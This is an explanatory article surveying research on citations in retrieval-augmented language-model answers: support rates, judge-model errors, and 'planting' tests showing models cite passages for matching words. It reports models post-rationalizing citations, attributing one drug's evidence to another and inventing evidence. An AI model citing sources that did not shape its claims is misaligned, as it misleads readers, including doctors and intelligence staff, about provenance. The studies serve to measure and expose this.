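# Post-rationalized citations in retrieval-augmented language-model answers

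## What is a citation in a retrieval-augmented answer, and how can it fail?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and a language model then answers a question with those documents in its input. Many RAG systems also mark the sentences of the answer with citations, usually a bracketed number that points to one of the documents. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call this marker "a promise about provenance". A reader who follows the number expects to find the fact in that document, and will usually assume that the fact came from it.

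A citation can fail in two ways. It may point to a real document that does not support the claim, meaning that a reader could not infer the claim from it. Or the document may support the claim but have played no part in producing it, because the model drew the claim from its training. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model reaches a claim without relying on a document and then cites that document for it.

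### From question to cited answer

A RAG system might answer the question "What is the capital of Germany?" from a collection of encyclopedia articles. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of such a system into seven stages. In the indexing stage, before anyone asks a question, software converts the articles to plain text, cuts them into short passages and stores each passage in two searchable forms. One form records the words in the passage, and the other is an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

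The system first turns the question into search queries, and may reword it, split it into parts or add synonyms. In a technique called HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), a model drafts an answer before it has received any documents, and the system searches with that draft. If the draft is "Berlin is the capital of Germany", the search would tend to return passages that agree.

Retrieval first collects many candidate passages. Word-based scoring ranks passages higher when they share the query's rarer words, while embedding-based scoring represents the query and each passage as lists of numbers and measures the angle between them. A slower, more accurate model then re-ranks the candidates. The textbook's sample program fetches 200 passages and keeps 8; Wallat and colleagues fetched 30 and kept 5.

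Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, point out that passages with similar embeddings are likely to be retrieved together, so the passages given to the model often resemble one another. Khan and Bhuyan, who used word-based scoring, retrieved five passages for each of 499 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. For 186 of the questions, all five passages came from one document. Several passages in the input may therefore support the same claim, and checking which ones support it is not enough to identify the one the model used.

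Next, the system removes duplicate passages and places the rest in the model's input with the question and instructions. Khan and Bhuyan instructed the model to answer only from the numbered passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. After the model writes its answer, the system displays the sources and logs the queries, the passages and their versions.

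Such a log shows which passages reached the model, but not which of them affected the answer. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues blurs this distinction a little. It describes its sample program as tracking which passages the answer used, but the program returns the list of citations produced with the answer.

### Parametric memory

A language model can write "Berlin" without retrieving any documents. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and many facts end up stored in them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) called this store parametric memory in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. Their system paired it with a searchable index of 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia.

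Even with a retrieval index, the system could answer from what its model had learned in training. On Natural Questions, when no retrieved passage contained the right answer, the system still gave it 11.8% of the time. A system that could only copy answers from passages would have scored zero on those questions. Clues in the passages may have helped with some of the correct answers, so the figure may overstate how often the system relied on memory alone.

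The design also allowed a closer look. The model computed the probability of an answer separately for each retrieved document and added up the results, with more weight on documents that matched the question well:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(document | question) × p(answer | question, document)

One variant repeated this sum for every token (a word or piece of a word), so Lewis and colleagues could see which document had contributed most at each point. When the model wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, a document that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* dominated at the word "Sun", but no document dominated for the rest of the title. The researchers then gave the opening words of the title to a similar model without documents, and it completed the title correctly. The first model had apparently used a document to start the title and parametric memory to finish it, so a model can rely on a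 document for only part of a short phrase. Most systems now put all their passages into one input, which doesn't provide this breakdown.

### When the citation gets attached

A document fetched after an answer is written cannot have shaped it, so a citation to that document cannot record where the answer came from. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Of the 126 approaches that drew on outside documents, 58% fetched them before writing, 18% afterwards and 4% during writing; in the remaining 20%, the user supplied the text.

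In many current systems, the model writes the citations along with the answer. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a Claude feature, describes one version. Software first splits the supplied documents into sentences. The model then writes citations in a fixed format as it answers, and software converts each one into the quoted passage and its location.

This order allows a citation to show which passage the model used, but does not ensure that it does. A language model writes from left to right and chooses each citation based on the text so far and the evidence in its input (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025, *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*). By the time it adds a citation marker at the end of the sentence, it has already written "Berlin". It then predicts which citation number fits best. That number may belong to the passage that led the model to write "Berlin", or only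 to a passage that contains the word. Wallat and colleagues likewise conclude that such citations may reflect the model's process but are not guaranteed to.

Even a system of this type can first write a draft without citations. In Wallat and colleagues' set-up, Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG, predicts which documents are relevant, predicts which ones to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them. In 522 answers, the final version cited fewer documents than the model had picked for citation in the second step. The researchers took this mismatch as a reason to doubt the citations, though the model may simply have picked more documents than the answer needed.

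Other systems write the whole answer first and look for sources afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call the resulting citations unfaithful by design. That is clearly true when the model wrote without any documents. It is slightly too strong when the model had documents in its input and an independent search supplied the citations, since that search may by chance return a document that did shape the answer. A reader could not tell from the citation that this had happened.

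Saxena and colleagues nevertheless recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes work. In their human evaluation, every claim was properly supported in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, against 69% where the model cited as it wrote. They also measured the precision, recall and coverage of the citations, and speed. None of these results shows whether a document influenced the answer, so the recommendation holds for readers who want a source to check a claim against, but not for those who want to know where the claim came from.

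One variant of late citation uses information from when the model wrote the answer. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that let the model answer without citations and then trace the sources from its internal signals, such as its attention patterns, which govern how much each part of the input feeds into each new word. Because those signals come from the model's own computation, they could in principle carry information about which sources the model used that a fresh search cannot provide.

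The remaining order is to select the evidence before writing. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a model marks relevant snippets in the source documents, sorts them into groups, and writes one sentence from each group. It chooses the most probable next sentence given the sentences so far and the next group of snippets. That group then serves as the sentence's citation. In one question-answering test, the citations were about 65 tokens per sentence, compared with more than 2,100 for a method that cites whole documents.

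Of the three orders, this one ties the citation most closely to the writing, but parametric memory can still have an influence at two points. It can add to a sentence while the model writes it. It can also affect which snippets the model selects. For question answering, the model is instructed to find snippets that answer the question, so if its parameters already hold the answer "Berlin", it may pick a snippet because it matches that answer. Slobodkin and colleagues scored their citations for support and length, so their results don't show how often either happens.

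### Support and use

Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation by three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The document is one of those that the system retrieved for the question.
2. The document supports the claim.
3. The document causally affected the claim.

They apply the second and third conditions to the claim, not to the words that carry the marker. In an answer about penguins, the marker may follow only the word "tallest", while the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. A page that merely contains the word "tallest" does not support that claim.

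Their own example is the question about Germany. In each cell of the table below the model answers "Berlin" and cites one retrieved document.

| | The document shaped the claim | The document played no part in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The document supports the claim | The model takes "Berlin" from a page with the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites that page. The citation is faithful. | The model produces "Berlin" from parametric memory, then cites the same page because it agrees. The citation is post-rationalized but correct. |
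| The document does not support the claim | The model draws on a page about Bonn, which is no longer the capital, and cites it. Nobody could infer "Berlin" from that page. | The model produces "Berlin" from parametric memory, then cites a page about Berlin's night-life because the word occurs there. The citation is post-rationalized and wrong. |

A reader who opens the cited page can catch both failures in the bottom row. The two cells in the top row are harder to tell apart because the answer, the citation and the page are the same in both. They differ only in how the model arrived at the word.

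Nobody can check the causal condition from an answer alone, so Wallat and colleagues derive two consequences that a faithful citation must satisfy. One is that if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, either the statement must change or the model must reach the same statement through different evidence or memory. Suppose the page now gives Bonn as the capital. If the answer changes to "Bonn", the page was influencing it. If the answer stays "Berlin", either the model was answering from memory all along, or it relied on the page before the edit and fell back on memory afterward. Under the definition, the original citation is faithful only in the second case, but the answer is the same in both. The researchers therefore left this condition untested, because they judged that current methods of looking inside models are not good enough.

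The other consequence is that adding irrelevant documents to the input should not change the citations if the answer stays the same. This is easier to check, and some experiments do so by planting words from an answer in an unrelated passage and seeing whether the citation moves there.

Both conditions are necessary but neither is sufficient, so a citation that passes may still be unfaithful. A failure is more informative, but interpreting it requires assuming that the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, as Wallat and colleagues acknowledge. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that a reliable evaluation has to examine the model's internal computation, because a model can produce identical text whether it took a fact from a document or from memory.

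Fabricated references are a separate problem. Early versions of ChatGPT, which had no retrieval, often produced broken links and invented titles or authors. These references are fairly easy to spot because their sources don't exist. In a RAG system the documents do exist, and software can make sure that every citation leads to one of them. Anthropic guarantees that its citations contain valid pointers to the supplied documents, and Wallat and colleagues found no case in which Command R+ cited a document outside the five in its input. A valid pointer rules out an invented source, but the citation could still belong in any of the table's four cells.

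### The other meaning of "faithfulness"

Many papers on RAG use "faithfulness" to mean support alone. In RAGAS, a set of automatic scores for RAG systems, faithfulness is the fraction of claims in the answer that the retrieved text supports (*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, 2026). A language model splits the answer into short statements and gives a yes-or-no verdict on each. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) reproduces this procedure and its prompts. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues gives a similar formula for faithfulness but counts whole outputs instead of claims.

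These scores compare the answer with the retrieved text as a whole. If some retrieved passage supports each claim, an answer can get full marks even when every citation points to the wrong passage, or when the model ignored the passages and answered from memory. Van Dort and Heuss distinguish between whether a source could support a claim and whether it caused the claim. A high faithfulness score in a product description or a paper on RAG usually measures the first.

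### Why a cited report matters in intelligence and targeting

An intelligence summary is a short account of a situation, compiled from many reports for a commander or staff. A target nomination is a formal proposal to attack a person, place or object. It sets out the evidence and goes to someone with the authority to approve it.

The reader of an intelligence summary rarely has time to go through the reports behind it. The citations let staff find an original, see who reported it and when, and work out whether two sentences rest on two reports or on the same one. In a target nomination, the cited report, intercept or database entry is the evidence, and the person who decides judges the proposal largely on that evidence. If a sentence places a man at a depot on Tuesday and cites a report, an officer will judge the sentence by whether the report's source saw him or only heard about it, how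 far away the source stood, and whether the source has been wrong before.

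## How often does the cited document fail to support the claim?

Measuring support means pairing each claim with its citation, opening the cited document and judging whether a reader could infer the claim from it. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people do this for four AI search engines, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentences. Most later studies use a language model as the judge, which lets them check many more citations, but the model's mistakes affect the measured rate.

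*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 systems on 100 PhD-level research tasks. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted each statement and its cited web address from the finished reports, merged statements that repeated the same fact from the same page, and decided whether the page's text gave enough evidence for each. The four deep research agents, which search the web many times before writing a long report, had support rates from 78% (OpenAI) to 90% (Perplexity). The other 12 systems were models with ordinary search tools, and their rates ranged from 39% (Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro) to 94% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). A long report can contain many errors even when its support rate is high. Google's agent scored 81% and averaged 111 supported citations per report, which implies about 25 unsupported ones.

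### Working links and unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) reported lower rates for 14 newer models. They drew 130 queries from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, two sets of web research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. Software then split each report into sentences, matched them to citations and tested whether each link opened. A judge model decided whether the cited page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

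| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Pixtral Large | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
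| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences. For GPT-5.4, 94% of the pages were on topic, so someone who skimmed them would notice little wrong, but only about half of those pages supported the sentence. The other three models, Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of queries, so their figures are based on few reports.

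These rates depend partly on how much of each page the judge saw. For the topic check, it saw only the first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. This probably had little effect, because most pages make their topic clear early on, and any resulting errors would make the relevance scores too low. The effect could be much larger if the fact check used the same shortened text, because the judge would mark a sentence as unsupported when the supporting figure appeared later in the document. The paper mentions the cut only for the topic check, but its pseudocode passes the page text to both checks under the same name, so it is unclear whether the fact check used the whole page.

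The judge passed a sentence if the page supported it or was consistent with it, and failed it if the page contradicted it or did not contain the facts, or if the judge was uncertain. Failing a sentence whose facts are absent from the page is right for measuring support. But the paper calls the result "factual accuracy", and a true sentence with the wrong link also fails, so a score of 48% does not mean that 52% of the sentences were false. Passing sentences that are merely "consistent" with the page makes the support rate too high, while failing the uncertain cases makes it too low, because a closer reading would have found support for some of them. The paper doesn't say how many verdicts fell into each group.

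The way the software matched sentences to citations probably also lowered the rate. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software assigned it to all the uncited sentences before it. If a model wrote two sentences of background from memory and then a third with a citation, the judge compared all three with the cited page. When a sentence cited several pages, the software scored each page separately, so two pages that each supported half of the sentence could both fail.

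The sample size is also uncertain. The share of queries for which a model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%. That pattern could not come from 130 queries per model, so each model may have answered only 30. Overall, the 39% to 77% range probably underestimates support, and small differences between models in the table mean little.

### Search depth

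Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, the searches and other actions that an agent can take before it answers. Support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 46% | 43% | 38% | 36% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 74% | 69% | 61% | 62% | 59% | 58% |

At every limit, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model given more passages is more likely to credit a fact to the wrong page or merge facts from two pages.

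That is plausible, but the claims may also have changed. An agent with 150 tool calls can add many more fine details than one with two, and fine details are easier to get wrong. The experiment can't separate these explanations unless the claims stay the same. The paper also gives no sample sizes, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower in the main benchmark (54%) than at any depth in this test. The downward trend in both models is therefore more informative than any one figure.

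A much larger study found, by contrast, that citations failed less often in answers that contained more of them. For *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ten search-connected models to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A judge model scored 761,495 citations on a five-level scale for how well the citing sentence reflected the cited page. Overall, 30.6% scored in the bottom two levels, ranging from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. This failure rate fell from 35% to 28% as the number of citations per answer rose.

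The two results don't necessarily conflict, because an answer can contain many citations after only a few searches. The trend may also arise because the models that cite most happen to be the accurate ones, in which case it is weak evidence about what happens when a single model adds citations.

Seo and colleagues describe their failure rates as lower bounds. They could fetch only 58% of the distinct web addresses, and the missing pages were disproportionately from forums, which they consider more likely to be problematic. Their inference is reasonable for source quality, which they scored separately, but less clearly so for whether a source supports the claim, since a model can summarize a forum post accurately.

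### Claims without a supporting citation next to them

A rate per citation leaves out claims that have no citation. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, started from the claims instead. They obtained 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek. About 48,700 of the replies involved a web search. They also sent 1,000 of the ChatGPT users' prompts to recent models from the same four companies.

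Judge models split the answers into single claims and looked for a page that supported each one. They began with the citation immediately after the claim, then tried the other citations in the answer, and finally the pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. The results varied by platform and setting:

- The adjacent citation supported 30% to 46% of claims.
- Another citation in the same answer supported a further "substantial fraction", which the paper plots but does not state as a number.
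- A retrieved but uncited page supported 14% to 53% of claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.
- For at least 15% to 20% of claims, the judges found no support in any of these pages.

When only an uncited page supports a claim, the search found the evidence but the answer does not direct the reader to it. Some platforms also cite few of the pages they retrieve. In the donated conversations, Grok cited 1.8% of the pages its searches returned, compared with 13.3% for ChatGPT and 34.1% for DeepSeek.

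Amani and colleagues suggest that the claims with no support found came from parametric memory. The researchers could also have found no support because they could not read some of the cited pages. The claims with no support found were the least accurate. For ChatGPT, a separate accuracy check gave them an average of 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

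### Partial support

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how often a source supports only part of a claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a judge model checked 4,649 citations that three models made to real biomedical papers. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. Counting partial support as a success therefore raises the support rate from 37% to 84%.

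*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims backed by exact quotations, gives its judge a set of categories for how a claim can go beyond its quotation. The claim may add a number or a mechanism that isn't in the quotation. It may also extend a finding about one group of patients to everyone, or present an association as a cause.

Claude Sonnet 5 made a related error in an example from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026). It cited a real source that uses temperature to explain how seismic waves weaken near the boundary of the Earth's core, but used real numbers from that source to argue that the minerals in the rock were responsible. This single example does not show how often such errors occur. The support rates in these studies all come from models released by mid-2026, so they do not show whether the newest models make such errors less often.

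### Evidence about the wrong thing

A cited source can also support a very similar claim about a different subject. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studies clinical RAG answers that present evidence about one drug as evidence about another. Suppose a doctor asks about drug X, and the system retrieves a trial in which 40% of patients improved on drug Y. If the answer attributes that result to drug X, the paper is real and the number is correct, but the paper doesn't show that drug X works.

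Automated checks can miss this error if they only test whether the content of a claim appears in the retrieved text. Splitting an answer into short statements may make them more likely to miss it. For example, the statement "40% of patients improved" no longer names the drug, so a judge could compare it with a trial of a different drug and mark it as supported.

Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models under conditions designed to provoke misattribution. At the hardest settings, the models made this error in 8% to 87% of cases, and models with extra medical training were among the worst, at up to 86.7%. When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents, the misattribution disappeared, but the models invented evidence instead.

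The deliberately difficult tests show how badly a model can fail, but a deployed system is a better guide to how often users will see the error. In one such system, Caruzzo and colleagues found the error for 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs, and the rate rose to 13.6% for recently approved drugs. These figures come from a single system and are rates per drug-disease pair, not per citation.

### Mistakes by automated judges

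A judge model can reject a citation that supports its claim or accept one that doesn't. If p is the true share of supported claims, r the fraction of supported claims that the judge wrongly rejects, and a the fraction of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts, then:

measured rate = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a

Suppose 75% of claims are supported, and the judge rejects 20% of those and accepts 5% of the unsupported ones. The measured support rate is then 61%, which is 14 points too low, even though the judge is correct 84% of the time. The judge's overall agreement rate with people is not enough to correct the measured rate, because it does not show which kind of error is more common.

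Many studies report little even about how often the judge agrees with people. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to calibrate their judge, but gave no agreement rate. Amani and colleagues reported 93% agreement between the judge and people on 30 examples. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 98%. Their three human annotators agreed with each other only 78% of the time, and their agreement after correction for chance was 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Such a low value can arise when nearly all the examples belong in one category, but it still makes the human labels a weak standard for testing the judge.

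Seo and colleagues did a more thorough validation. Three people labeled 200 examples for each scoring dimension, and the judge's chance-corrected agreement with the majority was between 0.79 and 0.88 on every task.

The measured rate can change considerably with the model used as judge. In *OpenBioRQ*, a GLM model classed 15.9% of citations as pointing to the wrong paper, while Claude Opus classed 10.6% that way. Opus flagged a smaller share of the citations by Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 than the GLM judge did, but a larger share of those by GLM-5.1 (64.9% against 56.7%). The GLM judge may have been biased toward a related model, but there were only 97 GLM-5.1 citations, so the difference could be due to chance.

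Human experts also make mistakes. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to assess claims from their fields without assistance, and the specialists were right on 60.8% of the claims with known answers. Deciding whether a technical claim is true is usually harder than checking it against one page, so experts probably make fewer mistakes when judging whether a source supports a claim. Still, the result suggests caution about treating human labels as the correct answer when the claims are specialized.

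### Why the rates differ

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Distinct statements with a cited page that gives enough evidence | 78–90% for research agents; 39–94% for models with search |
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentence-page pairs in which the page supports the sentence or is consistent with it | 39–77% for the 11 proprietary models; 24–51% for the other three |
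| Seo and colleagues | Citations scoring at least 3 out of 5 for how well the sentence reflects the page | 69% overall; 55–88% by model |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Citations to real papers that support the claim | 37% fully; a further 47% partly |
| Amani and colleagues | All claims, cited or not, that the adjacent citation supports | 30–46% |
| Caruzzo and colleagues | Drug-disease pairs for which a deployed system used evidence about the wrong drug | 7.8% |

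In the three studies at the top of the table, between a tenth and a half of citations failed for most systems. The rates depend heavily on what the researchers divided by. Amani and colleagues divided by all claims, so uncited claims lowered their figure, which would not happen with a rate per citation. *DREAM* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. It gave an open-source research agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 58.15 for factuality but only 4.78 for citation integrity, mainly because the agent rarely tied its claims to sources. Onweller and colleagues tested the same model with different agent software and found support for 54% of the sentences that had citations.

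Broken links can have a similar effect. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses from ten of the systems in DeepResearch Bench. Between 5% and 18% did not open, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed, since an internet archive had no record of them. For Google's research agent, 18.5% did not open, which is about the same share of its citations that Du and colleagues had found unsupported. If their judge counted citations to unreachable pages as unsupported, broken links could explain much of that share. *OpenBioRQ* avoids this ambiguity by scoring support only for citations to papers that exist.

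How often a citation fails also depends on the size of the cited text. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, asked small open models to cite both a document and the exact words that support each claim. On biomedical questions, Qwen3-8B scored 58 out of 100 for choosing the right documents but only 6 for the right words. The second score compares the model's quotation with a passage selected by annotators, so another passage stating the same fact would count as wrong. Even so, a model can cite the right document without being able to identify the sentence that supports the claim.

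Some citation scores do not measure whether the cited document supports the claim. Perplexity's *DRACO* (2026) grades research reports on 100 tasks, using criteria that experts wrote for each task. On average, 4.8 of the 39.3 criteria per task concern citations, and these mostly reward citing primary sources. A report could meet such a criterion by citing the right document while misstating its contents. The paper reports that Perplexity's own system came first in every category, but this does not show that its citations had the highest support rate.

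Retrieval also makes a difference. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) told models to give an identifier from PubMed, a database of medical papers, for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 577 distinct identifiers from memory, and 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields. That share is far higher than the rate of wrong papers in *OpenBioRQ* for the two models that gave more than 1,000 citations each, although the studies used different models and questions.

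These differences make it hard to tell whether newer models cite better. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, yet their newer models scored 39% to 77%, while the older research agents that Du and colleagues tested in the original benchmark scored 78% to 90%. The drop need not mean that models got worse, because the studies used different judges, agent software and ways of matching citations to claims. Du and colleagues had a judge model extract each statement with its citation, whereas Onweller and colleagues applied a citation to the uncited sentences before it. To find out how much of the gap comes from the models, researchers would have to score the same reports with both methods.

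## How often does a citation follow matching words instead of the evidence?

Checking a claim against its cited page shows whether the page supports the claim, but not why the model chose that page. The model may have chosen it because the page states the fact, or only because it contains some of the same words. Researchers use the planting test to try to distinguish these cases. They copy a few words from the model's answer into a document the model did not cite for that claim, then ask the question again and see whether the model now cites the altered document.

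### The planting test

Khan and Bhuyan give an example from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They asked it "Who plays Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight?" and supplied five numbered passages. The test then had three steps:

1. The model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited passage 1, which comes from an article about Ledger and states this fact.
2. Software copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of passage 4. That passage summarizes the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentions neither Ledger nor the film.
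3. The model answered again from the altered passages. It gave the same answer but cited passage 4.

Passage 1 was still in the input, unchanged, so the model did not need a new source. A reader who opens passage 4 would find a cartoon plot followed by half a sentence.

The software always copies the four consecutive words of the claim that contain the most characters. The second answer may word the claim differently, so the software searches that answer for the sentence that best matches the original. The two sentences must share at least 30% of their combined distinct words. Only a citation on the matching sentence counts, so a citation to passage 4 for some other claim does not affect the result.

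### Command R+ and the 57% figure

Wallat and colleagues introduced the test, using Command R+ and 1,444 questions from Natural Questions. Command R+ marks the words that each citation covers, typically about four tokens, and the researchers planted those words in another passage. In one case, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited documents 1 and 2. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and supplied it as document 5. The model then cited documents 1, 2 and 5.

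They planted words in three kinds of document. The alteration sometimes changed the answer, so they counted only the cases in which the marked words appeared again:

| Document that received the words | Cases tested | Words appeared again | Planted document cited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from a search for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant according to the model, but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
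| Cited in the same answer for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

An earlier preprint, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), gives the same three rates. The abstract of the published version presents the highest as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", and *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) repeats that claim. The figure is actually the share of planted documents that the model cited in one of the three conditions. The published paper's conclusion describes it more accurately, as a share of the insertions.

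The researchers discarded answers in which the words did not reappear, because these had no matching statement whose citations they could compare. If those answers count as cases where the citation did not follow the words, the rates fall to 9%, 39% and 35%.

The way Command R+ produces citations may have raised the rates. It drafts an answer before adding citations, so citing is largely a matter of finding documents that fit the existing wording. This could encourage word matching, but the researchers did not try a template without the draft.

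The published version also checks whether the planted documents might really have supported the claims. Whenever the model had cited a planted document, the researchers ran the model again with only that document. It produced the original words in 14% to 21% of cases. With only documents it had originally cited, it did so in 30% to 41% of cases by the paper's counts, although the upper figure in the paper's text is 43%.

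The researchers had expected a rate near zero for the planted documents and a higher one for the original sources. The model may have answered from memory, or the planted words may have worked as a hint. Treating every planted document that was enough on its own as a legitimate source lowers the 57% to 45% (216 of 476). The low rate for the original sources could mean that some of the original citations were post-rationalized, or just that the model words its answers differently from one run to the next. A run with no documents would have shown how often memory alone was enough, but the paper does not report one.

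### A control without planting

A model might cite the altered document even if nobody had planted anything in it. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compare each planted run with a control in which the planted words are absent:

attributable rate = P(cites the document | words planted) − P(cites the document | no words planted)

They tested Qwen2.5-7B on about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID use Wikipedia passages, while RAGTruth uses other web text. Like Wallat and colleagues, they planted words in three kinds of passage. The control made a much larger difference for one kind than for the other two.

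Some of the passages in which the researchers planted words were ones the answer already cited for a different sentence. Suppose an answer cites passage 1 for a film's star and passage 2 for its director, and the researchers plant the star's name in passage 2. If they count any citation to passage 2 in the new answer, they will usually find one, because the answer still cites it for the director. Counted this way, the model cited the planted passage in 79% to 90% of cases. Without planting, it cited the passage in 100% of cases, since the researchers had picked only passages that the answer already cited. Subtracting the rate without planting from the rate with planting gives an attributable rate of −10 to −21 percentage points across the four datasets. The 79% to 90% rate came entirely from how the researchers chose the passages, though without this comparison it would have looked like strong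 evidence of post-rationalization.

When they counted only citations attached to the targeted claim, planting did have an effect of 11 to 20 points. Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate, which was 10.6 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 13.5). The 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for the same kind of document doesn't need this correction, because they had already counted only citations for the targeted statement.

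Khan and Bhuyan's main measure uses passages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. Here the control changes nothing. Taking the four words away restores the original input, and the original answer did not cite that passage for the claim. The control rate is therefore zero, and the raw rate equals the attributable rate:

| Dataset | Uncited passage: citations moved | Rate | 95% interval | Random passage: attributable rate |
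|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% | 2.1% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven following matching words instead of the evidence. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. They could not explain why the rate on RAGTruth was so much lower. Its passages come from a different kind of source and its answers are longer, and either difference might matter. A model's rate on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

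The control rate of zero assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Khan and Bhuyan had the model pick the most probable token at every step, which should ensure this. They confirmed that the inputs were identical but did not rerun the model. Outputs can still vary under such settings. *KLM* cites a study by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs of five models configured to be deterministic. The true control rate could therefore be slightly above zero.

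Khan and Bhuyan did run the control for random passages. The four models together cited the random passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%). That is reassuring, but a model is unlikely to cite a passage on an unrelated subject anyway. It might switch citations more often between two passages on the same subject, even with nothing planted.

Khan and Bhuyan describe the planted passage as sharing nothing with the claim except the planted words, but they did not check this. The search had returned the passage for the same question, so it may already have supported the claim. This is especially likely on Natural Questions, where all five passages often came from one document. Because the model could cite only one passage per sentence, the planted words may have determined which of two supporting passages it cited.

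The random passages largely avoid this problem because they come from searches for other questions. Their rates, from 2.1% to 10.8%, are therefore better estimates of how often planted words lead a model to cite a passage that does not support the claim.

Neither study added unrelated words for comparison. The control shows that adding the four words caused the change, but not whether it did so because they matched the answer. Khan and Bhuyan always put the words at the end of the passage, and they acknowledge that this position may have had its own effect. Putting four words from an unrelated answer in the same place would show how much of the effect comes from matching.

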